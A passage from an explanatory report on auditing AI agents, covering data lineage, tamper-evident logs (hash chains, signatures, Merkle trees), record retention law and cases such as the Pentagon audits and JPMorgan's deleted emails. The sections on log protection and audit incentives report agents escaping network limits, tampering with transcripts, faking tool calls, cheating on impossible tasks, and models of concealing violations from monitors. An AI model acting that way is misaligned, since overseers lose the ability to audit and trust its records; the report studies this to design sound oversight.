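Suppose the agent puts a wrong procedure code on claim 88213, and the insurer pays too little. The hospital's software enters the payment, bills the patient for the rest and includes the payment in a monthly revenue report. The agent also saves a note that this insurer accepts the code, and it reads the note the next night while correcting six other claims. D then contains 11 items: the claim, the payment entry, the bill, the report, the note and the six other claims. Correcting claim 88213 fixes only one of them. If nobody deletes the note, the agent may keep making new errors.

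The list D usually includes too many items. The revenue report may cover 9,000 claims, so the error hardly changes it, but D still includes every budget document that used the report. Staff can narrow the list by recalculating each item with the right code and checking whether the result changes. D can also miss items, because the lineage record ends wherever someone retypes a figure into a spreadsheet or the data passes to another company.

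The same search is useful for the insurance code, which was wrong in the database from November 3 until 09:00 on December 1. If the hospital lists everything that used version 1, it may find that its staff and other software had been sending this patient's details to the old insurer for weeks before the agent did.

### Copied text in clinical notes

Information is especially hard to trace in hospitals, because doctors and nurses often copy text from one note into the next. For *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (2022), Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia examined more than 104 million notes, written from 2015 through 2020 about nearly 2 million patients of the University of Pennsylvania's health system. They found that 50.1% of the text duplicated earlier text about the same patient. The share rose from 33.0% in notes from 2015 to 54.2% in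 notes from 2020.

Copying can make it hard to tell where a statement came from. If a doctor writes "history of diabetes" by mistake and colleagues copy it into 11 later notes, the file seems to contain 12 observations when there was only one, and correcting the first note leaves the other 11 unchanged. About 46% of the duplicated text in the study came from a different author, so the person named on a note is often not the one who first wrote a copied statement. The study did not measure how much of the copied text was wrong, and some duplication is harmless or useful, such as an up-to-date list of medications.

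An agent that reads the file could easily treat the 12 notes as strong confirmation. A lineage record that begins with the agent's reading would be accurate, but it would trace the diagnosis only to one note or to all 12. The hospital could compare the notes to find the earliest one with the same words, as the researchers did on a large scale. This fails if the text was reworded, and agents that summarize notes routinely reword them. An agent that writes into patient files should therefore store a link to the source of each statement.

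### The Pentagon's financial audits

The Pentagon shows what can happen when a large organization can't trace its figures to their sources. On November 16, 2026, it failed its annual financial audit for the ninth year in a row (*Pentagon fails ninth straight audit despite progress in organising finances*, The Straits Times, 2026). It has failed every year since the first department-wide audit in 2018.

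The department's chief financial officer, Jules Hurst, said that 14 of its 25 separately audited units had passed, up from 11 the year before, and that they held 56% of its assets. This is real progress, but the 56% includes audit opinions that the department does not expect until January and February 2027, according to its statement, summarized in Newsroom America's *Pentagon Says Clean Audit Opinions Will Cover Majority of Its Assets* (2026).

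The most detailed recent account of the problems is DoW OIG's *The FY 2025 DoW Financial Statement Audit Explained* (2026), which covers the previous year's audit. DoW OIG is the office of the Pentagon's inspector general, and "DoW" stands for Department of War, the department's secondary name. The auditors issued a "disclaimer of opinion", meaning they could not get enough reliable evidence to judge the accounts, so, as with an undecidable rule, whether the figures are right remains open.

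Several of the 26 major weaknesses were failures of lineage:

- The department had trouble maintaining a complete list of its transactions. Auditors test a sample from such a list, so a transaction that isn't on it has no chance of selection.
- Documents supporting its spending were often missing, incomplete or inconsistent.
- In the last two quarters of the fiscal year, staff made more than $859 billion in accounting adjustments without proper documents to show why each change was needed or correct.
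- Some property, including some from the F-35 fighter program, was not in the official property system at all.

The $859 billion is the total size of the adjustments, and nobody has shown that the money is missing. Many of the adjustments may have been right, but the auditors can't tell which, much as the billing auditor can't judge a changed claim without its earlier value and the reason for the change.

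Old software makes tracing harder because data passes through many systems before it reaches the final accounts. The inspector general counted 297 major financial systems in the 2025 audit, while the Straits Times report from November gives 149. The department planned to retire only 39 systems by the end of September 2027, so the two figures may cover different things. Retiring a system also puts lineage at risk if nobody keeps its old data readable. In November 2025, DoD OIG published an audit of how well the department manages data from retired financial systems.

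The department has now asked auditors to rely less on its internal checks and to test more balances directly, for example by traveling to bases and counting the inventory. This can establish what the Pentagon owns today without perfect records, but the inspector general warns that it won't necessarily fix the underlying weaknesses. Auditors can't use the same method for the billing agent, because nobody can go back and check what a database contained at 02:10.

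Hurst told Reuters that "passing the audit is ultimately a time problem" and that AI lets auditors test more data. The department uses AI tools from Palantir and xAI to help match its accounts and prepare documentation. These tools may well find an invoice faster than a person can, but they can't recover one that nobody kept. An explanation that AI writes years later is also poor evidence of why someone made an adjustment.

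### When one truck becomes two

Some of the Pentagon's errors would remain even with good lineage. Reuters' *Too many trucks, too many zeros* (2026) describes how the US Army recorded more vehicles than it owned. Staff typed serial numbers by hand into a maintenance system and sometimes entered the letter O instead of a zero, which caused the system to register a new vehicle. The Army found the duplicates after it combined data from many systems.

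A lineage graph could describe both entries for the truck correctly, including who typed each one and when, and still represent one truck as two. *Operational Identity* (Case, 2026) analyzes this kind of problem, in which an organization declares a rule for when two records refer to the same thing and its software applies its own rule. If the software separates two records that the declared rule treats as the same thing, that pair proves that the rules differ. This can happen even when each record is correct and the software is consistent.

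Case also proves that a system can pass such a check and later fail it without any change to the software or the records. This can happen when newly added history shows that two records refer to the same thing. In the hospital, a patient who changed her name might have two files, only one of which restricts disclosure. If the agent read the other file, the lineage would be flawless and the auditor would find no restriction. The auditor should therefore search for duplicate files before concluding that the agent followed the rule.

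### Bank risk data and the orders against Citigroup

Banks need lineage for figures that combine data from many systems. Suppose a bank has lent a company $300 million, holds $80 million of its bonds and stands to lose $120 million on other contracts with it, for a total exposure of $500 million. If one system lists those other contracts under the name of a subsidiary, the risk report may show only $380 million. A manager who doubts the figure must be able to trace it to the individual entries.

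In the 2008 financial crisis, many banks could not add up such exposures quickly or accurately. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, an international group of central banks and regulators, responded in 2013 with 14 principles known as BCBS 239. Eleven apply to banks and cover matters such as the accuracy, completeness and timeliness of risk data. The largest banks were supposed to comply by January 2016. In its 2023 progress report, the committee found that only 2 of the 31 banks it assessed fully complied with all the principles, and that no principle was fully in place at every bank.

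The principles are international standards that national regulators have to enforce. US regulators acted against Citigroup over similar problems, but under their own banking laws. In October 2020, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, ordered the company to fix its risk management, data governance and internal controls. The OCC also fined Citibank $400 million. In July 2024, the two regulators imposed about $136 million in further penalties because the company had made too little progress, including on data quality.

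The orders were still in force in October 2026. *Citi Readies Audit to Seek End of Federal Oversight and Speed Growth* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Citigroup aimed to give regulators an internal audit by the first quarter of 2027, hoping they would then lift the orders. Even if regulators agree immediately, the repairs will have taken more than six years, and Citigroup has far more money to spend on its data than most hospitals do.

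## Protecting records from alteration

The patient complained a week after the billing agent's night of work. In that week, an administrator with permission to edit the email log could have deleted the entry for the 02:16 email, leaving the auditor with a record of only two of the three emails. The log is good evidence only if the hospital can show that nobody changed it, a condition that Nian and colleagues call evidence integrity.

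Organizations can protect a log in several ways, listed here from weakest to strongest:

| Protection | What someone needs to change an old entry unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Editable table | permission to edit the table |
| Append-only store | control of the store's settings, or of the disk underneath |
| Hash chain | the same control, plus a program that recalculates every later hash |
| Signed entries | also the signing key |
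| Outside copy | also the cooperation of whoever holds the copy |

An append-only store lets a harness add entries to its log but not change or delete old ones. However, an administrator can usually change the setting that enforces this. Hash chains, signatures and outside copies let an auditor detect that an entry was changed, though they don't prevent the change.

### A hash chain with three entries

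In a hash chain, the hash stored with each entry depends on both the entry and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ eₙ)

Here eₙ is the new entry, hₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, ‖ joins the two, and H is the hash function. A common choice for H is SHA-256, which turns data of any length into 32 bytes. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

SHA-256 is too long to work out by hand, so here is a toy version. Multiply the previous hash by 31, add the dollar amount in the new entry, and keep the last three digits. Starting from 0, a log of three claim changes looks like this:

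```
entry   claim   new amount   calculation                 hash
1       88213   $240         31 × 0   + 240 =    240     240
2       88240   $310         31 × 240 + 310 =  7,750     750
3       88307   $155         31 × 750 + 155 = 23,405     405
```

Suppose someone later changes the second amount to $910. The auditor recalculates the hash, gets 31 × 240 + 910 = 8,350, and keeps 350. The log has 750, so the auditor can detect the edit. If the person also replaces 750 with 350, the third entry no longer matches, because 31 × 350 + 155 = 11,005 gives 005 and the log has 405.

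But someone who controls the whole log can replace 405 as well. The hashes are then 240, 350 and 005. Each follows correctly from the one before, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. A program could do this almost instantly for a real log with thousands of entries. The forgery fails only if somebody else wrote down 405 before the change.

Sharif's proposed log format uses a chain of this kind. Each record contains the SHA-256 hash of the complete previous record, including that record's own hash field. Before hashing, the software converts each record to a standard layout so that a harmless change in spacing or order doesn't look like tampering.

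This format's hash chain doesn't reveal every alteration. Each record's hash is stored in the next record, so someone could change the last record without breaking the chain. Someone could also cut off the end of a log. The session's closing record would then be missing, but a crash can have the same effect, so its absence doesn't prove tampering. Because every session starts a new chain, someone could delete a whole night's session without breaking any other chain. The hospital could detect this by keeping a separate chained list of sessions.

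### Signatures and outside copies

The signer makes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check it. If the hospital signs every entry, a person who rebuilds the chain also needs the private key to sign the altered entries.

How well a signature protects a log depends on who can use the signing key. In Sharif's format, signatures are optional and are made with the agent's own private key. If the agent or an administrator can reach that key, either could change the log and sign it again. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested coding agents with a safer arrangement, running the signing program on the host computer, outside the sealed environment where the agent worked. But Ghosh acknowledges that outsiders have to trust that the key stayed on the host.

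A signature also doesn't prove when someone made it. An administrator with the key could write an entry today and date it last week.

An outside copy helps with both problems. Suppose the hospital sends its latest hash to an outside accountant every morning at 06:00, and the accountant records when it arrives. The hash is 32 bytes long and reveals nothing useful about any patient. If anyone rewrites the night's log after that, the final hash will no longer match the accountant's copy. This doesn't protect the log before 06:00, so sending a hash every few minutes would be better.

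The accountant's copy of the hash can reveal a change but can't undo it. To recover the original entry, the hospital needs a full copy of the log stored somewhere the culprit couldn't reach.

### Merkle trees

Suppose an insurer doubts that the hospital logged a particular email at the time. The log has a million entries, and the accountant holds the final hash. With the chain described above, the hospital would have to give the insurer that entry and every later one so that the insurer could recalculate the final hash. This would disclose a great deal about other patients.

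A Merkle tree, named after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, allows a much smaller proof. The software hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. With four entries, the tree looks like this:

```
              root = H(h12 ‖ h34)
             /                   \
    h12 = H(h1 ‖ h2)      h34 = H(h3 ‖ h4)
      /        \            /        \
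     h1        h2          h3        h4
     |         |           |         |
  entry 1   entry 2     entry 3   entry 4
```

The hospital can prove that the tree includes entry 3 without showing the insurer the other three entries. It gives the insurer entry 3, h4 and h12. The insurer hashes entry 3 to get h3, combines h3 with h4 to get h34, and combines h12 with h34 to get a root. If this matches the root that the accountant holds, entry 3 was in the log when the accountant received the root.

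The proof takes one hash for each level of the tree, so a log of n entries needs log₂ n hashes, rounded up. For a log of about a million entries (2²⁰ = 1,048,576), the proof is 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. Doubling the length of the log adds one hash.

A hash in a proof can still reveal the entry behind it if that entry is short enough to guess. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (2026) lists salting as a defense. The software adds a random value to each item before hashing it, so nobody can test a guess without knowing that value.

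The hospital could rebuild a Merkle tree as easily as it could rebuild a chain, so the root is useful to an auditor only if someone other than the hospital holds a copy.

### Entries that were false or missing from the start

All these methods protect an entry only after software has written it. If a bug caused the harness to log "approved by mjones" when Jones had approved nothing, the chain would preserve that entry just as well as a true one. Staff might trust the false entry more because it has a valid signature.

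An unbroken chain also can't show that the log is complete. If a clerk's desktop assistant never sent anything to the log, every hash and signature would still match. In its list of possible attacks, *Verifiable Random Sampling* distinguishes altered items, which hashes and signatures protect against, from omitted items, which only external evidence can reveal. For the billing agent, that evidence could be the mail server's count of messages.

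### Who should be able to change the log

The hospital should not let the agent change its own log. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests escaped their network restrictions and broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) cites an investigation in which at least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with their transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained faked tool calls. Some agents tried to alter local logs, but these were not the authoritative record.

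Those agents were working on hacking tasks, and an agent that corrects insurance claims may never try anything similar. In a pilot of 40 runs, Ghosh gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 the opportunity to edit its own transcript, and it never did, though the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. In a separate demonstration, Ghosh used a script to rewrite the agent's transcript once. The rewrite hid two tool calls from a simple keyword checker that read the transcript, but the signed record outside the agent's environment still had both.

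The people who run the agent shouldn't be able to change the log either. The log might show that a supervisor approved an email carelessly, or that an engineer gave the agent the wrong permissions. Both may be honest, but if they could have edited the log, the auditor has to consider whether they did.

The hospital could keep its logs in a separate account run by a team that has no part in billing. The harness could add entries and auditors could read them, but nobody who configures the agent could delete entries or switch off the logging. The team that runs the account could still tamper with the log, so an outside copy would still be worth having. A small clinic may not have two separate teams, so it would have to rely more on an outside company.

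### The SEC's rule for brokerage firms

US securities rules once required brokerage firms that kept electronic records to use only write-once storage, known as WORM ("write once, read many"), which prevents anyone from overwriting or erasing a record. The SEC's *Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) amended Rule 17a-4(f) to also let firms use a system that allows changes, as long as it keeps an audit trail from which someone can recreate the original record. The amendments took effect in January 2023, and firms had to comply by that May.

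A staff guide, SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023), explains that the time-stamped trail must include:

- every change to a record or part of one, and every deletion
- the date and time of each action that creates, changes or deletes a record
- the identity of the individual who did it, if applicable
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to recreate the original

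The SEC wanted firms to be able to use the systems they already run their business on. This is sensible for records that have to change, but it gives an auditor more to check. With write-once storage, the auditor mainly has to confirm that the storage works as described. If a firm relies on an audit trail instead, the auditor also has to confirm that the trail records every change, including any an administrator makes directly in the database.

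The billing agent could use both designs. Claims have to change, so an audit trail suits the claims database. Nobody has a good reason to edit the harness log, so write-once storage suits it better.

The requirement to identify an "individual" is hard to apply to agents because the guide doesn't explain what a firm should record when an agent changes a record on a person's behalf. A cautious firm would identify both the agent and the person.

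### The FDA's rule for electronic records

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulation 21 CFR Part 11 covers electronic records that companies must keep under FDA rules, such as the results of tests on a drug. Section 11.10(e) requires secure, computer-generated audit trails that record the date and time when someone creates, changes or deletes a record. Changes must not obscure earlier entries. The equivalent on paper is crossing out a wrong figure with a single line so that people can still read it.

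Part 11 doesn't require write-once storage, so it is closer to the SEC's newer option than to the older one. The SEC's rule is more explicit about deletion, because it requires firms to be able to recreate a deleted record. Section 11.10(e) doesn't mention recreating records, but a company that permanently erased a test result would struggle to argue that it hadn't obscured an earlier entry.

Neither rule covers the hospital's billing log, but a recent FDA case shows what can happen when staff can delete their own data. In a warning letter to the drug company Ava on April 14, 2026, FDA (2026) described a laboratory where staff shared a username and password on equipment that tests drugs for impurities. Analysts also had administrator rights that let them change and delete data. Investigators found several deleted test sequences in a computer's recycle bin. The sequences came from a gas chromatograph,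 an instrument that separates the chemicals in a sample. Some were from checks that the instrument was working properly, and others were from tests of how well a drug keeps over time.

The investigators could see these files only because nobody had emptied the recycle bin. People may have deleted some of them for innocent reasons, such as having started a run by mistake. But a recycle bin can't show files that people have already cleared from it.

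Ava replied that an employee had broken its procedures by deleting files without telling a supervisor or the quality department. It also blamed a software update that had let users bypass access restrictions, and said it had disabled automatic updates. The FDA found the response inadequate because, according to RAPS's *FDA cites firms for CGMP violations, failure to submit PMA application*, it lacked an adequate review of how far the data problems extended and what they had affected. Tighter permissions protect future results, but they can't restore confidence in results from the period when analysts could delete files.

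The case also suggests that a hospital should recheck who can edit its logs after each software update.

Such letters to drug companies are formally based on different rules, the manufacturing requirements in Part 211, according to *FDA Warning Letter Due to Inadequate Controls over Data Deletion*. That article covers a letter sent four days earlier to Fareva Amboise, a French company the FDA faulted for weak controls over who could change its production records.

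An older case shows the value of an audit trail that keeps working. At the Czech company Interpharm Praha, laboratory staff had full access to the software that processed test data, according to *Comprehensive Data Manipulation*. They could delete data, remove samples from a test sequence and adjust results by hand. The audit trail didn't prevent such actions, but it recorded them in more than 5,000 of its roughly 9,000 entries. Those entries don't all necessarily indicate fraud, because manual adjustment is sometimes legitimate. Inspectors at Ava had to rely partly on a recycle bin, but those at Interpharm could use the trail to see how often staff had intervened.

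### When audits encourage concealment

A plan to audit an AI agent may change the evidence the agent leaves behind if the agent responds to incentives. *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) analyzes this with a theoretical economic model and does not measure how real agents behave.

In the model, an agent chooses between an authorized action and an unauthorized one. If it chooses the unauthorized one, it also decides how much effort to put into hiding it, for example by rewriting a command history. The provider commits in advance to a random method of checking, and the agent knows the odds. The provider also sets the agent's objective, including the size of any penalty. Some agents gain more from a violation than others.

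A simplified version shows the main result. Let g be the agent's gain from a violation, q the chance of an audit and F the penalty if the audit finds the violation. With concealment effort c, let k(c) be the cost of hiding and d(c) the chance that an audit finds the evidence. The agent breaks the rule if, for some c:

g − k(c) > q × d(c) × F

Suppose the penalty is 20 points. An audit finds 90% of open violations and 30% of hidden ones, and an agent loses 2 points by hiding a violation. One agent would gain 3 points from a violation and another would gain 10.

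| | Audits of 10% of runs | Audits of 25% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Expected cost of an open violation | 1.8 | 4.5 |
| Expected cost of a hidden violation | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| Agent that gains 3 | violates openly | follows the rule |
| Agent that gains 10 | violates openly | violates and hides it |
| Chance of catching a violation | 9% | 7.5% |

More frequent audits deter the first agent, but they also make it worthwhile for the second agent to hide, so the provider catches a smaller share of the violations that remain. A provider that looked only at how often it caught a violating agent might conclude that the extra audits had made things worse, or that few violations were left to find.

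A larger penalty would solve this problem as long as some evidence survives. If 25% of runs were audited, a penalty of 107 points would deter the second agent too. If only 1% were audited, a penalty of about 2,700 points would be enough. A provider can choose very large penalties when it trains an agent, whereas fines on people are limited by what they can pay.

If the second agent could use its 2 points to erase the evidence completely, the provider would have no chance of finding the violation. The agent would come out 8 points ahead however often the provider audited and however large the penalty. According to Gans and Holden, no combination of audits and penalties can deter every type of agent when erasing the evidence takes fewer points than the violation gains. The provider then has to protect the evidence, make concealment take more points, or reduce the gain from breaking the rule,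 for example by giving the agent credit for stopping when it can't complete a task properly.

This is a reason for the hospital to put log protection ahead of more frequent audits. The hospital doesn't train the agent, so it can't set the penalty, but it can store the log where the agent can't alter it. It should also hide the audit schedule from the agent. In the model, an agent that can find out which runs the provider will audit may behave well only on those, and larger penalties don't prevent this.

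Protected records are not enough by themselves to deter cheating. In Gans and Holden's reading of the Hugging Face incident, the evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. Most of the tasks the agents discussed with one another had never been solved by any OpenAI model. The worst penalty the agents expected was losing credit for the task, and they would have received no credit if they had stopped, so they had little to lose by cheating.

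*Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), another theoretical paper, also finds that a more credible check gives agents a stronger incentive to tamper with any evidence they can reach. In *Fixed or just hidden?*, Hochberg (2026) models training that penalizes only the cheating a monitor detects, and finds that such training can replace open cheating with hidden cheating on tasks the system isn't confident it can solve.

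Real agents may respond differently, because they don't necessarily weigh what they stand to lose and gain as the models assume. In Ghosh's experiments, Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 programming tasks that had no honest solution. When Ghosh added the sentence "This session is recorded." to its instructions, it cheated on 6, which fits the prediction that oversight deters some violations. Ghosh then offered Claude a second way to run commands and falsely described it as unrecorded. Claude still cheated on 4 tasks, but never used the second way to do so. Four cases are too few to test the prediction about concealment, and the cheating was visible in the code Claude submitted, so hiding its commands would have gained it little.

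## How long records last and who can obtain them

A tamper-proof log can't help an auditor if the hospital's software has already deleted it on schedule. The patient in the billing example complained after a week, but many complaints come later. Under HIPAA, patients generally have 180 days after learning of a problem to complain to the US health department, and the department can seek penalties for up to six years after a violation.

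### From creation to disposal

When the harness writes an entry, it can attach a label that governs the entry's whole life:

```
record       run 7f3a, step 58
class        billing, contains patient data
keep until   2032-12-01
legal hold   none
```

The date comes from a retention schedule, the hospital's list of record types and how long it keeps each one. Classifying a record works best when it is created, because the harness can identify then which database a reply came from. Later, someone would have to read the text to see whether it contains a diagnosis.

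Older entries usually move to cheaper storage, where retrieving them may take hours. The hospital also has to keep whatever it needs to read them. If it loses the encryption key in the third year of a six-year retention period, it can't read the entries for the remaining years.

A legal hold suspends deletion. In US civil cases, an organization must preserve relevant evidence once it reasonably expects a lawsuit. The hospital's lawyers would identify the patient, the run and the dates, exclude matching records from the deletion program, and ask the provider and the insurers to do the same. Someone should then check that deletion has stopped, because a memo to staff does not stop a scheduled program.

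A legal hold can preserve only records that still exist. In May 2025, a judge in The New York Times's copyright lawsuit ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones that users had deleted. The obligation ended that September. The order preserved no conversations from customers with zero-retention agreements, because OpenAI had not stored them.

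When a record's retention period ends, the hospital should delete the record and its backups, and note what it deleted, when and under which rule. Without that note, an auditor can't distinguish routine disposal from a cover-up. Deleting an entry also breaks the hash chains described earlier. One solution is to keep patient data in a separate store and put only a salted hash of it in the chain. The hospital can then delete the data and the salt without breaking the chain.

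### When the shortest-lived piece expires

Suppose the patient complains on August 1, 2027, eight months after the night in question. The hospital keeps its log of the agent's actions for six years, but it deletes the text the model read after 30 days and sent emails after 90. The auditor can see from the log that the agent opened this patient's record at 02:14 and emailed an insurer at 02:16. But the hospital deleted the text on December 31, 2026, and the email on March 1, 2027. The auditor therefore can't tell from the hospital's records whether the email contained the diagnosis, even though the hospital will keep the action log for over five more years.

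If an auditor needs several pieces of evidence to decide a rule π, and piece *i* lasts for a time Tᵢ, the rule stays decidable for:

T(π) = min(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ)

If several copies of a piece of evidence exist, Tᵢ is the lifetime of the longest-lasting copy the auditor can obtain. To check whether the disclosure rule was followed, the auditor needs the restriction on the patient's file (kept for six years), the recipient's address (six years) and the content of the email (90 days), so the check is possible for only 90 days. If the insurer keeps its copy of the email for seven years and agrees to share it, the check is possible for six years. Keeping the action log for ten years would not extend the period in either case.

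To plan how long to keep its records, a hospital can list the rules it expects to have to answer for, find the record behind each one that expires soonest, and extend that record's retention period first.

### What the rules require

Few of the legal periods come from rules written with agents in mind.

| Rule or contract | Who keeps the record | Period | When it applies | Agent prompts and tool calls |
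|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard API terms at OpenAI and Anthropic | provider | usually up to 30 days | as of 2025 | clearly covered, with any tool results sent to the model |
| Zero-retention agreement | deployer, if anyone | none at the provider, with some exceptions | by contract | lost unless the deployer keeps them |
| EU AI Act, Article 12 | nobody (a design duty) | no storage period | from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028 | events covered, full prompts unclear |
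| EU AI Act, Article 19 | provider of a high-risk system | at least six months | same dates | same logs as Article 12 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26(6) | deployer of a high-risk system | at least six months | same dates | whatever the system logs automatically |
| SEC Rule 17a-4 | brokerage firm | three years for business communications, six for some account records | now | messages to customers covered, prompts disputed, tool calls doubtful |
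| HIPAA documentation rules | hospital | six years from creation, or from when a policy was last in effect | now | policies covered, ordinary agent logs disputed |

Providers change their terms often, and some products store conversations until the customer deletes them. Providers set retention periods for their own purposes, such as detecting abuse, so a customer shouldn't treat a provider's stored records as an archive.

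HIPAA's six-year retention period clearly applies to the hospital's written policies and to actions that the rules require it to document. The rules also require software that records activity in systems holding patient data, but lawyers disagree about whether every resulting log entry counts as documentation. A separate provision lets patients request a list of certain disclosures from the previous six years. The list can omit routine disclosures for payment but must include improper ones, and a hospital that has deleted the emails may be unable to tell which were improper.

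### The EU's logging duties

The EU's AI Act places its main logging duties on "high-risk" systems, which must be technically able to record events automatically throughout their life (European Commission, *Article 12*). Providers must keep those logs for at least six months (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*), and deployers have a matching duty (European Commission, *Article 26*). The retention period must also suit the system's purpose, and data-protection law can override it. Banks and other financial institutions keep the logs as part of the documentation that financial law already requires.

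In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties but did not change their content. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. A system already in use before the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030 even if their design has not changed. For agents already in use, much will depend on whether replacing the model counts as a significant change.

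Even in Europe, the billing agent probably wouldn't be high-risk, because the list of high-risk uses doesn't include correcting insurance claims, though it does include deciding who qualifies for public health care.

Both retention duties apply only to logs under the party's control. If a software company builds an eligibility agent on another company's model and sells it to a hospital, the model's supplier may hold the only copy of the full prompts. Yet that supplier is neither the provider nor the deployer of the high-risk system. The 2026 regulation partly addresses this problem by requiring the company that sells the system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance, and it adds fines for failing to do so. Such an agreement could cover prompts, but the regulation doesn't mention them. Most suppliers of free and open-source components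 are exempt, though suppliers of general-purpose models are not.

### What the SEC may change

US securities regulators have no retention rule specific to AI, according to a panel of lawyers and compliance executives reported in PYMNTS's *AI Recordkeeping Raises Compliance Questions for Financial Services Firms* (2026). Saurack advises firms to apply their current retention schedules to AI records, which generally means keeping them for at least three years.

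The uncertainty about prompts comes partly from the old wording of Rule 17a-4. The rule covers communications relating to a firm's "business as such", a phrase it has used without a definition since 1961, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. The SEC scheduled two record-keeping proposals for October 2026, one for brokerage firms and one for investment advisers. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reports that the brokerage proposal would clarify or remove the phrase. The SEC labels both proposals "deregulatory" in its agenda, so they will probably narrow what firms have to keep. Neither seems to have appeared by early December, and a proposal has to go through public comment before it can change the rule.

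In *Modernizing Communications and Record Retention Rules*, SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, proposes a uniform three-year retention period and a narrower scope. According to the law firm Gibson Dunn, the proposed definition for brokerage firms would cover substantive written messages to customers or among registered staff, where at least one person involved is registered with the firm.

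If the SEC adopted that definition, most of an agent's records would probably fall outside it. A tool call to a database is not a message to a customer, and an agent that receives a banker's prompt is not registered staff. Even an email from an agent to a customer might be excluded if no registered person took part. Firms would still have to supervise their business and could keep the logs voluntarily, but investigators could no longer rely on the communications rule to have preserved them.

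### What storage costs

Suppose the hospital's agents grow to 10,000 runs a day, and each run produces 2 megabytes of prompts, tool calls and results:

10,000 × 2 MB = 20 GB a day
20 GB × 365 × 6 = 43,800 GB, or about 44 TB over six years

At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, the full archive would cost about $880 a month, or twice that with a backup.

The estimate assumes that the archive stores each piece of text only once. A harness typically resends the whole history to the model at every step. If a run has 50 steps and each adds 40 KB, the final input is 2 MB, but saving every input in full takes 51 MB. The six-year archive would then be about 1,100 TB. Storing each new piece once, with a short list of which pieces the model received at each step and in what order, preserves the same evidence in far less space.

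With tiered retention, the hospital would keep everything for a while and then only part of it. For example, it could keep full records for 180 days, then reduce each run to a 50-kilobyte action log, except for the 1% of runs that someone has flagged:

| Tier | Storage after six years |
|---|---|
| Full records, first 180 days | 3.6 TB |
| Action logs, remainder of six years | 1.0 TB |
| Full records of flagged runs, remainder of six years | 0.4 TB |
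| Total | 5.0 TB |

This saves 89% of the space but less than $800 a month. It also loses what the auditor needed in the August complaint, because the 02:16 email looked routine at the time and nobody would have flagged it. Cost alone is therefore a weak reason for a large hospital to discard the full records after 180 days, and privacy is a better one.

### JPMorgan's deleted messages

In 2019, JPMorgan's brokerage arm was deleting messages from the 1970s and 1980s that it no longer had to keep. Employees also deleted messages from early 2018, which the firm had to keep for 36 months, according to PLANADVISER's *J.P. Morgan Fined $4M for Recordkeeping and Outsourcing Failures*. The firm lost about 47 million electronic communications from some 8,700 mailboxes, covering January 1 to April 23, 2018, according to the SEC's June 2023 order, quoted in NYU Law's *J.P. Morgan Securities LLC*.

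The firm believed the clean-up could not permanently delete these messages. Its archiving vendor had stated in writing that they carried a code preserving them for 36 months, but according to a summary on JD Supra, this assurance was wrong for the Chase data.

JPMorgan then couldn't meet subpoenas and document requests in at least 12 investigations, eight of them by the SEC, according to Global Relay's *SEC says JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million emails*. The effect of the missing messages on the outcomes is "unknown – and unknowable", according to the SEC order quoted in Financial Planning's *JPMorgan mistakenly deleted 47 million records, SEC alleges*. The SEC treated the deletion as a mistake and fined JPMorgan $4 million, much less than the $125 million the bank had paid over messages it never captured.

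JPMorgan afterward applied its own 36-month coding. A simple test might have revealed the problem earlier. The hospital can run such a test by putting a dummy record in each part of its archive, running the deletion program on it, and checking whether the retention setting blocks the deletion. Testing only one part would not have been enough at JPMorgan, where the fault affected only some of the data.

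### The Army's missing field records

US Army units in Iraq and Afghanistan were supposed to keep field records, such as daily journals and reports on fighting and casualties. A 2012 investigation by ProPublica and The Seattle Times found that dozens of units had lost, destroyed or never kept these records. An Army search described in ProPublica's *Lost to History* found no records on hand for at least 15 brigades that served in Iraq between 2003 and 2008, or for at least five that served in Afghanistan. Another 72 units had some records, but too few for an adequate history.

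Some records were deliberately destroyed for security reasons. The Washington National Guard's 81st Brigade received orders to erase its hard drives before leaving Iraq in 2009, because they held confidential information that could not leave the country. The orders came a year after new guidelines on safeguarding records.

The Army and Central Command, which ran the wars in both countries, also each considered some records the other's responsibility. The Army's records agency stored what units sent in, but units didn't have to send anything.

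Gaps in military records made some veterans' disability claims harder to prove. Christopher DeLara, a clerk who also served as a gunner on convoys in Baghdad, first applied for benefits for post-traumatic stress in 2006. He won on appeal in March 2011, after his former company commander confirmed in writing that he had come under fire. Lorenzo Campbell injured his knee during a 2004 rocket attack and waited four years for approval. The state Guard told him that records of the attack were classified and had stayed on computers in Iraq.

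Other problems contributed to both delays. DeLara's discharge papers lacked his deployment dates, and the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) at one point attributed his symptoms to bipolar disorder. Campbell's medical file had no record of his visit to a doctor. The VA said missing field records were not a major cause of delay, since witness statements and medical files can substitute for them, and in 2010 it relaxed the evidence it required for post-traumatic stress. But the VA also said it didn't track how often its searches for unit records found nothing, so it has little data to support its claim about delays.

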